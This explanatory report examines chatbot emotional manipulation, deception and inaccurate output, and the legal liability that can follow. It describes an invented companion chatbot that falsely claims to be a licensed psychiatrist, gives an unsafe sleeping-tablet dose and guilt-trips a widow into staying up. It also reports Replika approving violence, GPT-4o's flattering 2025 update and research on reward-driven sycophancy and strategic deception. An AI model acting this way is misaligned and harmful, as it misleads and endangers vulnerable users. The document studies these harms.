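# Emotional manipulation, deception and inaccurate outputs by chatbots: definitions, evidence of harm to users, and liability

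## What are the three harms, and what does liability mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots have become some of the most widely used software in the world, and people use them for both office work and personal troubles such as grief. Some users say that chatbots have harmed them, and their complaints are of three kinds. Emotional manipulation is influence that exploits feelings such as guilt or loneliness instead of giving reasons. Deception is output that systematically leads a user to a false belief, for example about what the chatbot is. Inaccurate output is a false statement presented as fact, which researchers call a hallucination when the model has made it up. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying money to the person who suffered it.

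### How a chatbot produces a reply

Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The app always combines the user's message with other text before sending it to the model. The combined text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company behind the app writes and that users normally do not see. These instructions may set the tone, rule out certain subjects and say what should happen if someone mentions suicide. Many companion apps then add a character description with a name, a personality, a past and perhaps an opening greeting. The rest of the text consists of the conversation so far, any notes the app has saved about the user, and the new message.

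From all of this, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The choice is partly random, so the same message can get different replies. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a study body of the Virginia legislature, points out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that even a model's developers do not know in advance how it will answer.

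Several parties can therefore shape one reply. The developer trains the model, the app company writes the system prompt, and another user may write the character description. Character.AI, a companion app, developed around characters that users create. Its guide for creators, *character book*, describes a Quick mode for making a character in less than a minute and an Advanced mode for finer control. If a description calls the character a psychiatrist, the model is likely to write what a psychiatrist might write, unless its training or the system prompt counteracts this.

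### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, partner or character. Companies sell general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as tools for tasks. Both kinds of product use the same underlying technology, but they differ in their marketing and in the design around the model, such as a fixed persona or a long memory for personal details.

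Users pay little attention to the distinction between companion apps and general chatbots. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the most popular choice, at 78%. The commission concludes that it isn't useful for lawmakers to separate companion apps from other chatbots that people use for company, which may go a little far. The same study reports a test in which general assistants responded appropriately to simulated adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time and companion apps only 22.2% of the time, so the distinction does seem to be somewhat useful for judging risk.

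State laws differ in which chatbots they cover. California's statute, as the law firm Baker McKenzie summarizes it, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. That wording might well include a general assistant. New York's definition is narrower because the system must retain information from earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

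### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report that DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on 3 December 2026. It had 900 million weekly users in February. It is harder to estimate how many of these people want comfort or company, because the surveys ask different groups different questions.

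The most careful American figures come from the Pew Research Center. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. One of the survey's charts, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. A second chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that use for emotional support falls from 20% among people aged 18 to 29 to 2% among those 65 and over.

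Some published figures are much higher. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users," and that 31% of this group consider their chatbot a friend. But the group includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, while only 32% had used one to discuss their feelings and 20% had turned to one when lonely. Those last two shares equal about 9% and 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

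Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought help from it with their mental health, as have almost half of the users in severe psychological distress, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Both figures are shares of AI users, so they are weak evidence about the general population, though the second does suggest that people in severe distress are the most likely to seek this help.

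The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 people in Britain and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, which found that 31% of regular users go to chatbots for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority talk to characters on companion apps.

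Pew found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice (reported in Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). A separate study found that almost one in five adolescents seek mental health advice from chatbots (reported in Gotkine, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*).

### An invented conversation

The following conversation is invented, and so are the people and companies in it.

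Ruth is 61, recently widowed, and sleeping badly. She downloads a companion app and picks a character named Dr. Hale, whom a hobbyist described as a warm psychiatrist with thirty years of practice who enjoys talking late into the night. A small company runs the app and rents the language model from a larger developer. After a week of nightly chats, Ruth asks whether Dr. Hale is a real doctor, and the chatbot replies that he is a psychiatrist licensed in her state. She asks how many of her sleeping tablets she can safely take, and it replies four a night, although the leaflet sets the maximum at one. At one in the morning she types that she is going to bed, and it replies that the nights are unbearable without her, that everyone leaves in the end, and that surely she could stay a little longer.

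Ruth's conversation with the chatbot involves all three harms. The claim to hold a medical license is deception, since it gives Ruth a false belief about what she is talking to. The dose is an inaccurate output. The plea at bedtime is emotional manipulation, because it gives no reason why staying up would be good for Ruth and relies on guilt and pity. The categories overlap, since the license claim is also a false statement of fact, and scholars disagree about where the boundaries lie and whether deception requires an intent to deceive. One harm can also make another worse. Ruth has less reason to check a dose from someone she believes is her psychiatrist than one from a stranger on the internet.

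Nothing in the story so far shows that Ruth was hurt. She might read the leaflet, take one tablet and sleep, or she might take four, fall on the stairs and break her hip. The chatbot's output is the same in both cases, but only the second involves a physical injury, and most of the law about compensation depends on that difference. The chatbot's plea for her to stay is harder to classify in either case. If it made Ruth lose an hour's sleep, or over some months fall out of the habit of phoning her sister, a court may struggle to identify the loss and put a value on it.

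### The legal vocabulary

Most lawsuits over chatbot injuries are American, so the terms here come from US law, though other countries have close equivalents. An injured person who wants compensation normally relies on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The basic tort claim is negligence, which has four parts.

The first part is duty, an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. Ruth's lawyer would argue that a company offering intimate late-night conversation to lonely people owes them such care. The second is breach, which means the company fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, for instance by leaving questions about medicines unfiltered. The third is causation. Ruth must show both that she would not have fallen but for the wrong dose and that a fall was foreseeable enough to make it fair to hold the company responsible. The defense would contest causation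 if she had been drinking that evening or had fallen twice the month before. The last part is damages, which lawyers use to mean both the loss and the money that compensates for it. Ruth needs to prove each part only to the civil standard of more likely than not.

Under product liability, the injured person in many legal systems need not prove that the company was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the injury. The defect may be in how a single item was made, in the design of the whole product line, or in missing warnings. Design and warnings matter most for chatbots. Ruth could argue that the design was defective because the company could feasibly have blocked characters from claiming medical licenses, and that the app should have warned her not to rely on it for doses. It is disputed whether software that produces words counts as a "product" in this sense. According to Baker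 McKenzie, plaintiffs typically plead design defect and failure to warn together with negligence, and some add claims for wrongful death, emotional distress or unjust enrichment (money that a company should not in fairness keep).

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Regulators and state attorneys general enforce it, and some statutes let consumers sue as well. A regulator can often act before anyone is hurt, because the misleading practice is itself the violation. An attorney general might object to the fake license even in the version where Ruth goes safely to bed, and might seek a fine or a court order to change the app. Florida took this route against OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October.

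### From complaint to judgment

Each stage of a lawsuit establishes something different, but news reports often blur the stages. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a compilation of court records that an app company published, uses the docket to trace one case through most of them.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, the plaintiff's account of what happened and why the law should provide a remedy. Everything in it is an allegation. On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia filed a complaint in a federal court in Florida, on behalf of herself and the estate of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the Character.AI app caused his death.

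The defendants may then file a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, without deciding what had caused the boy's death. The case could then move to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

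A settlement is a contract that ends a dispute, usually in return for payment and without any admission of fault. Garcia and the defendants told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had reached one in principle. On 15 October 2026 she dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again. The terms do not appear on the docket.

Garcia's case therefore never reached a judgment, the court's final decision on who owes what to whom. A judge may enter a judgment after a trial, or earlier if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. As of 25 October 2026, by Moen's count, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. No court had ruled on the state suits against OpenAI by that date either.

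### Who can be a defendant

Ruth could sue the developer that trained the model, on the theory that it supplied a dangerous component. The more obvious target is the operator of the app, which chose the model, wrote the system prompt and published Dr. Hale. The hobbyist who wrote the description is also a possible defendant, but probably doesn't have much money. If Ruth had asked about her tablets on a pharmacy chain's website, the chain would be another possible defendant. A business that uses someone else's chatbot to serve its customers gives the answers under its own name, and Baker McKenzie warns such companies that a bot's errors, such as offering a discount that doesn't exist, can create obligations for them.

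Sometimes one company fills more than one of these roles, and plaintiffs often sue other parties as well. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two co-founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing it with services does not amount to aiding a wrong. Judge Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet but allowed Garcia to try again, and she kept Google in the case. Naming several defendants also protects a plaintiff if one of them cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and a plaintiff who had sued only that company might have won and still collected very little.

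## How are emotional manipulation, deception and inaccuracy told apart?

Before Ruth's lawyer can choose a defendant or a claim, she has to decide what kind of wrong each of Dr. Hale's replies was, but the terms she needs have no agreed definitions. Philosophers have argued over the definition of manipulation since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists and regulators have made their own distinctions, usually to suit what they wanted to measure or prohibit.

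### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which forces the person to act. But that range also includes acts hardly anyone calls manipulative, such as dressing well for a job interview. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts most of the proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

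Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason completely would limit it to things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising, neither of which works nearly as well as people imagine. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more usable definition, under which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But guilt trips are rarely hidden. Defenders of the view can reply that a guilt trip the target has noticed isn't manipulation, because she can weigh it like any other consideration, and if she gives in she has acted on a bad reason. That reply is consistent, but it excludes the most blatant emotional appeals, which is awkward for anyone worried about companion apps. Ruth can see that Dr. Hale wants her to stay up. She may not see that the company could profit if she does, and some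 philosophers think a hidden aim of this sort is enough to make the influence manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI, defining manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see.

On the trickery view, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty state of mind. That state can be a false belief, which makes deception one form of manipulation, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago induces both in Othello. The view fits Ruth's case well, because her pity is misplaced if the chatbot does not suffer when she logs off. It fits nagging and emotional blackmail less well, because they may involve no trick.

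Those tactics fit the idea of pressure that falls short of coercion. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs the drug, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation among others. Noggle proposes that all the forms work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks the search for a strict definition is hopeless, because behavior is manipulative to the degree that it resembles the clear cases.

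The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, also doubts that one definition can cover all manipulation. He works through eight definitions and suggests that the best available for law and policy may be an influence that aims to affect thought or action, involves no lies or deception, and does not respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." He admits this is a bit too broad.

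One of his examples is a girl who cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. If the tears are real, the mother learns something she ought to take into account, and the girl may not be manipulating her. If the girl is faking, she is both deceiving and manipulating her mother. Dr. Hale's plea is hard to judge by this test because there may be no feeling behind the words. If there is none, the plea has the same effect as the fake tears, although nobody is faking.

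### Google DeepMind's definitions

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion, manipulation and deception for use in experiments. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior, and manipulation is a harmful subset of it. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinize. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

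DeepMind's definition of manipulation includes deception, while Sunstein's preferred legal definition excludes it. Dr. Hale's claim to have a medical license, if it counts as deliberate, is therefore manipulation under DeepMind's definition but not under Sunstein's. The difference matters little philosophically, but anyone comparing two statistics on manipulation needs to know whether each includes lies.

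DeepMind draws a more useful distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of trying to subvert someone's reasoning, and on this view manipulation always involves it, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behavior change in a way that is bad for her. If Ruth reads the plea, shrugs and goes to bed, she has suffered only process harm. Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies, and outcome harm by measuring changes in what people believe and do. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy because a good argument in the same conversation may also have changed the person's mind.

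Cohen argues that manipulation is not always harmful in itself, or even typically bad, because small manipulations, such as calming someone's insecurities, make social life easier. If he is right, a chatbot that flatters a shy user into phoning a friend has done nothing that needs excusing. The European Union's AI Act also focuses on outcomes, as it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

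### Sorting real conversations

The categories are harder to keep apart in actual chat logs. In *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analyzed 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted as screenshots on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two people coded 2,000 excerpts, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. The researchers classed 10,314 excerpts, or about 29%, as harmful and divided them into six categories containing 13 kinds of behavior. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful cases, false or misleading information 18.7%, and manipulation 3.5%.

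That last figure depends heavily on the coding rules. Each excerpt received a single label, so a reply that was both false and guilt-inducing counted in only one category. Controlling behavior was a separate category, at 6.2%, and included Replika telling a user to leave work early to spend more time with it, which many people would call manipulative. The scheme lists deception as a type of manipulation but puts a chatbot's false claims about itself under misinformation, so the claim about Dr. Hale's license could be coded as either. Users also chose which screenshots to post, so none of these percentages measures how often Replika misbehaved in ordinary use.

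Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in each harm as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, based on who started the harmful behavior and how deeply the chatbot was involved. This role may matter more for liability than the category of harm. In one excerpt, Replika proposed robbing a bank. In another, a user asked whether it was okay to hit their brother with a belt, and Replika approved. The company could more plausibly blame the user in the belt case, though it would still have to explain why its chatbot approved.

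### One phrase for all three harms

On 9 December 2025, 42 American attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, and used the term "delusional output" for nearly all the problems they described. They defined it as an output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user," and they included anthropomorphic outputs, in which a chatbot presents itself as having a body, feelings or a human life. One of their examples was "They are killing me, it hurts."

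The phrase "delusional outputs" is a little confusing, because "delusional" describes the chatbot's text and not the user's state of mind. A wrong train time is a delusional output in this sense, and so are the statements about Dr. Hale's license, the four tablets and the unbearable nights. The attorneys general define sycophancy separately, as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They describe both sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users against their own intentions.

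Merging the harms makes sense for enforcers, who want companies to test for bad outputs, warn users and fix the product. A broad term prevents a company from arguing at length that a reply was a mistake and not a lie. But the harms need different fixes, since better fact-checking might correct the train time but would do nothing about a character whose persona is to beg. The word "either" also makes the definition cover false statements that mislead nobody, such as a line in a story. The letter is a warning, and courts don't have to follow its definitions.

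### Can a program deceive without intending to?

Sunstein gives the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. He contrasts liars with patients who have memory disorders and fill the gaps with falsehoods they believe. A language model that invents a citation looks more like these patients than like a liar. If it has no intentions, it cannot deceive anyone by this definition, even if it misleads many people.

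Many AI researchers avoid this conclusion by defining deception through its effects. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count as deception any "outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs," and leave open whether machines have minds. In their example, a chatbot says that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The user would read the same sentence in each of three cases. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

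Shi and colleagues call a falsehood behavioral deception when it is a side effect of training, as with hallucination and probably most sycophancy. Strategic deception requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason. The two are ends of a continuum, and a chat log will rarely show where a reply falls on it. To find out, researchers vary the model's incentives, read its written reasoning or probe its internal workings, none of which Ruth could do with the screenshots on her phone.

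If deception doesn't require intent, some inaccurate outputs count as deception. The word "systematically" limits how many. A chatbot that gets one shop's opening hours wrong has made an error, while one that invents a source whenever a user asks for an obscure one regularly produces false beliefs. Telling the two apart therefore requires looking for a pattern across many conversations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) broadens the definition of hallucination to include flattery and overly reassuring answers to emotional messages, and argues that regulators who test only for accuracy will miss harms of this kind. A falsely comforting reply to a grieving user could thus be classed as manipulation, behavioral deception or hallucination, depending on the definition used.

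A reply can also deceive without containing a false statement. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that dozens of customers were satisfied with a painkiller, when there is no evidence that it works. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion, and distinguish it from fabrication and from omission, where the speaker leaves out something important. They surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models, and found that all 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission and only three touched on pragmatic distortion. A model could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks and still regularly mislead people.

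Some scholars prefer to keep intent as a criterion but redefine it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes a system's incentives to influence people from its intent, its covertness and the harm it does. Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman, in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), cite a test on which a system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior will affect one of its objectives. A system need not be conscious to meet this test, but applying it requires examining the model's internal workings.

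*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to an AI system the intentions of its designers, of the product or of the user, or else asking what effects were foreseeable, as negligence law does. Noggle's survey includes a similar proposal, that an algorithm manipulates if its designer took too little care to prevent it. People can also manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, without realizing that she is trying to make them feel guilty. Foreseeability is probably the most practical test for liability, because a judge can decide what a company should have expected without deciding anything about the minds of machines.

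Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of banal deception to *Raine v. OpenAI*. In banal deception, ordinary features such as a friendly tone or animated typing dots mislead people, and users contribute by treating the program as a person. The parents in *Raine* allege that ChatGPT fostered their teenage son's dependence on it and gave him information about suicide methods before he took his own life. Banal deception explains how harm could occur without anyone planning it. But if friendliness is deceptive, nearly every chatbot deceives nearly everyone, and it becomes hard to say what a particular company did wrong. Companies could also defend themselves by arguing that users took part in their own deception. Narwane and colleagues concede that responsibility is difficult to assign when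 users help produce the deception, and that children have less control over their part in it.

### Sorting Ruth's conversation and three harder cases

Suppose Dr. Hale makes three more remarks. Ruth says goodnight at ten, and the chatbot correctly reminds her that on Sunday she promised to stay until midnight. Another day it tells her with complete confidence that the pharmacy on her street opens on Sundays, which is false. Later she asks it to play a ship's surgeon in 1805, and it describes a sailor's last words so well that she cries.

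| Reply | False? | Likely to mislead? | Works on feelings? | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a licensed psychiatrist | Yes | Yes | Only by building trust | Deception |
| She can take four tablets a night | Yes | Yes | No | Inaccurate output |
| His nights are unbearable without her | Yes, if the chatbot feels nothing | Yes, if she believes it | Yes | Emotional manipulation |
| She promised to stay until midnight | No | Perhaps, by implying that someone minds | Yes | Emotional manipulation |
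| The pharmacy opens on Sundays | Yes | Yes | No | Inaccurate output |
| The surgeon's story | Yes | No | Yes | None |

These tests give almost the same answers for the false license claim and the wrong tablet dose, so they do not separate deception from inaccuracy. The two cases differ in how regularly the error occurs and what it is about. A character described as a psychiatrist will tend to claim a license to anyone who asks, and the claim concerns what the user is talking to. The wrong dose may have been a one-off error. If the app gave everybody the same wrong dose, that would also be deception under Shi and colleagues' definition. The pharmacy error would also be more than an inaccuracy if the chatbot falsely added that it had just checked the shop's website.

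The remark about the promise is hard to explain if manipulation is just lying. It is accurate, but it makes Ruth feel guilty toward something that, as far as anyone knows, cannot be let down. A reminder that her sister rang twice last week and Ruth did not ring back would also make her feel guilty, but that guilt would fit the facts, and a good friend might say the same.

The surgeon's story is false and moving, and nothing is wrong with it. Noggle thinks playing on the emotions in drama is not wrong at all, but the attorneys general's wording would cover the story because it is false. Ruth's app company might argue that Dr. Hale is just as fictional as the surgeon and that everyone knows it. The weak point in this defense is that Ruth sincerely asked whether he was a real doctor, and the chatbot answered in character.

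### Why the label matters in law

A regulator would probably start with the license, because it can act before anyone is hurt. The attorneys general also say that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal. If Ruth fell and broke her hip, she would do better to focus on the dose of her tablets. Claims for negligence, product liability and negligent misrepresentation do not require her to show that anyone meant to mislead her. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information that another person reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Her lawyer would gain little by calling the dose a lie, because Ruth would then have to show that somebody knew it was wrong.

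The bedtime plea is the hardest example to take to court if lawyers call it manipulation. Sunstein believes that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but he warns that a legal right would risk being both vague and too broad. He would start by banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrollment that cost people money and time. In *Manipulation as Theft*, he notes that even the worst manipulation may not count as fraud or deception. Lawyers therefore have a reason to present the plea as a deceptive claim about the chatbot's feelings, an unfair practice or a design defect instead. The attorneys general's letter allows for all three approaches by citing state laws on deceptive conduct, defective products and failure to warn.

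Relabeling doesn't solve the problem of loss. *Manipulation and the AI Act* observes that people kept on an app longer than they want may lose only the chance to do the laundry on a given day, but may lose years over time. Anyone is unlikely to sue over an hour of lost sleep. A regulator acting for all of an app's users is better placed to count their combined loss.

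## Why do chatbots behave this way when nobody tells them to?

Nobody at the company behind Dr. Hale wrote the sentence about his unbearable nights. The model generated it one likely word at a time, as it does all its text. A court may have to decide whether the company should have foreseen such a sentence and whether it could have sold a safer product. Both questions depend on what made those words likely. The cause is partly how developers train and grade their models and partly what an app company builds around them.

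### From text predictor to assistant

A model's training has two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document but isn't yet much of an assistant, and post-training then turns it into one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of post-training in which developers first train the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then use reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

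People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, that can score any answer. They show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the second model on those choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also train on material they generate from written principles, but human feedback still has a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic and academic co-authors.

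### How agreement earns reward

Chatbots can learn sycophancy from raters' choices. Suppose a user writes that cracking her knuckles will give her arthritis, as many people wrongly believe. One answer agrees with her and another corrects her. If raters tend to prefer the agreeable answer, the preference model will score agreement more highly, and training will make it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics of this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

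Most preference models assume that the odds of raters choosing one answer over another depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the gap is d, the odds are e^d to 1. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 higher, because e^0.41 is roughly 1.5.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give high-scoring answers while penalizing it for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the knuckle example, this multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the model originally agreed with the user 30% of the time, it will agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 59% at β = 3, so even a mild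 preference among raters can make the model agree more often than not.

The shift is much smaller when the original model strongly favors the correct answer. If it agreed only 1% of the time, β = 3 raises that to about 3%. Corrections can also win even when raters usually prefer agreement, because the preference model depends on the average strength of preference across pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. A few corrections that raters strongly favor can therefore outweigh many mild votes for agreement.

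By 2024, Mrinank Sharma and other researchers had found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeable answer kinder, or may simply share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They offer this only as a conjecture, but it is worrying because users who press the thumbs-up button in a chat app are always rating answers to their own prompts.

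To see how often real reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user, the researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. For those prompts, picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches produced more sycophancy, while for the rest it produced more truthful corrections. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, a model that had gone through reinforcement learning agreed with mistaken users more often than its predecessor did.

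Not every preference model makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that confirm a distorted belief or take over a personal decision. Selecting answers by its scores did not increase such replies much, but it did not reduce them either, so the preference model was hardly a safeguard. The grading was also noisy. Users gave conversations of this kind more thumbs-up ratings than average, so raw user ratings seem riskier to train on than a carefully built preference model.

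### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large-scale example came soon after, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

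The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the knuckle example, the company had given more weight to a signal that probably favored agreement more. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

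No one at OpenAI seems to have wanted the model to flatter users, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests before the update's release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI chose to release it based on their reaction, which it later called "the wrong call." Because users often like flattery, asking them whether they like a model is a poor way to detect it.

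A plaintiff could use this history to argue that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could answer that the testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and that none had explicitly reported sycophancy. That answer would be weaker for a later release by OpenAI or anyone else who trains on user ratings, because OpenAI has now published an account of how the problem arises.

### Why models invent facts

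Invented facts have a different origin, beginning in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models rarely misspell words but often get birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays don't, so a model has little basis for getting one right if it appeared in that text only once or not at all. The model has still learned what sentences about birthdays look like, so it can produce a plausible one with the wrong date.

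Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a base model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus some terms that are usually small. So no base model could reliably write true birthdays if it were impossible to learn to tell them from false ones.

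Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning adapts Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know." It is consistent with how rarely models get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear in the text many times. It does less to explain invented references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. For these, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database at storing titles.

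Post-training should teach the model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a model that makes up a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, for an average score of 1/365 instead of 0.

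They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, the confidence a model ought to have before it answers, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) and simplifying shows that this is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2; its own formula gives 3.) "I don't know" scores zero under both systems.

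| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score when an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

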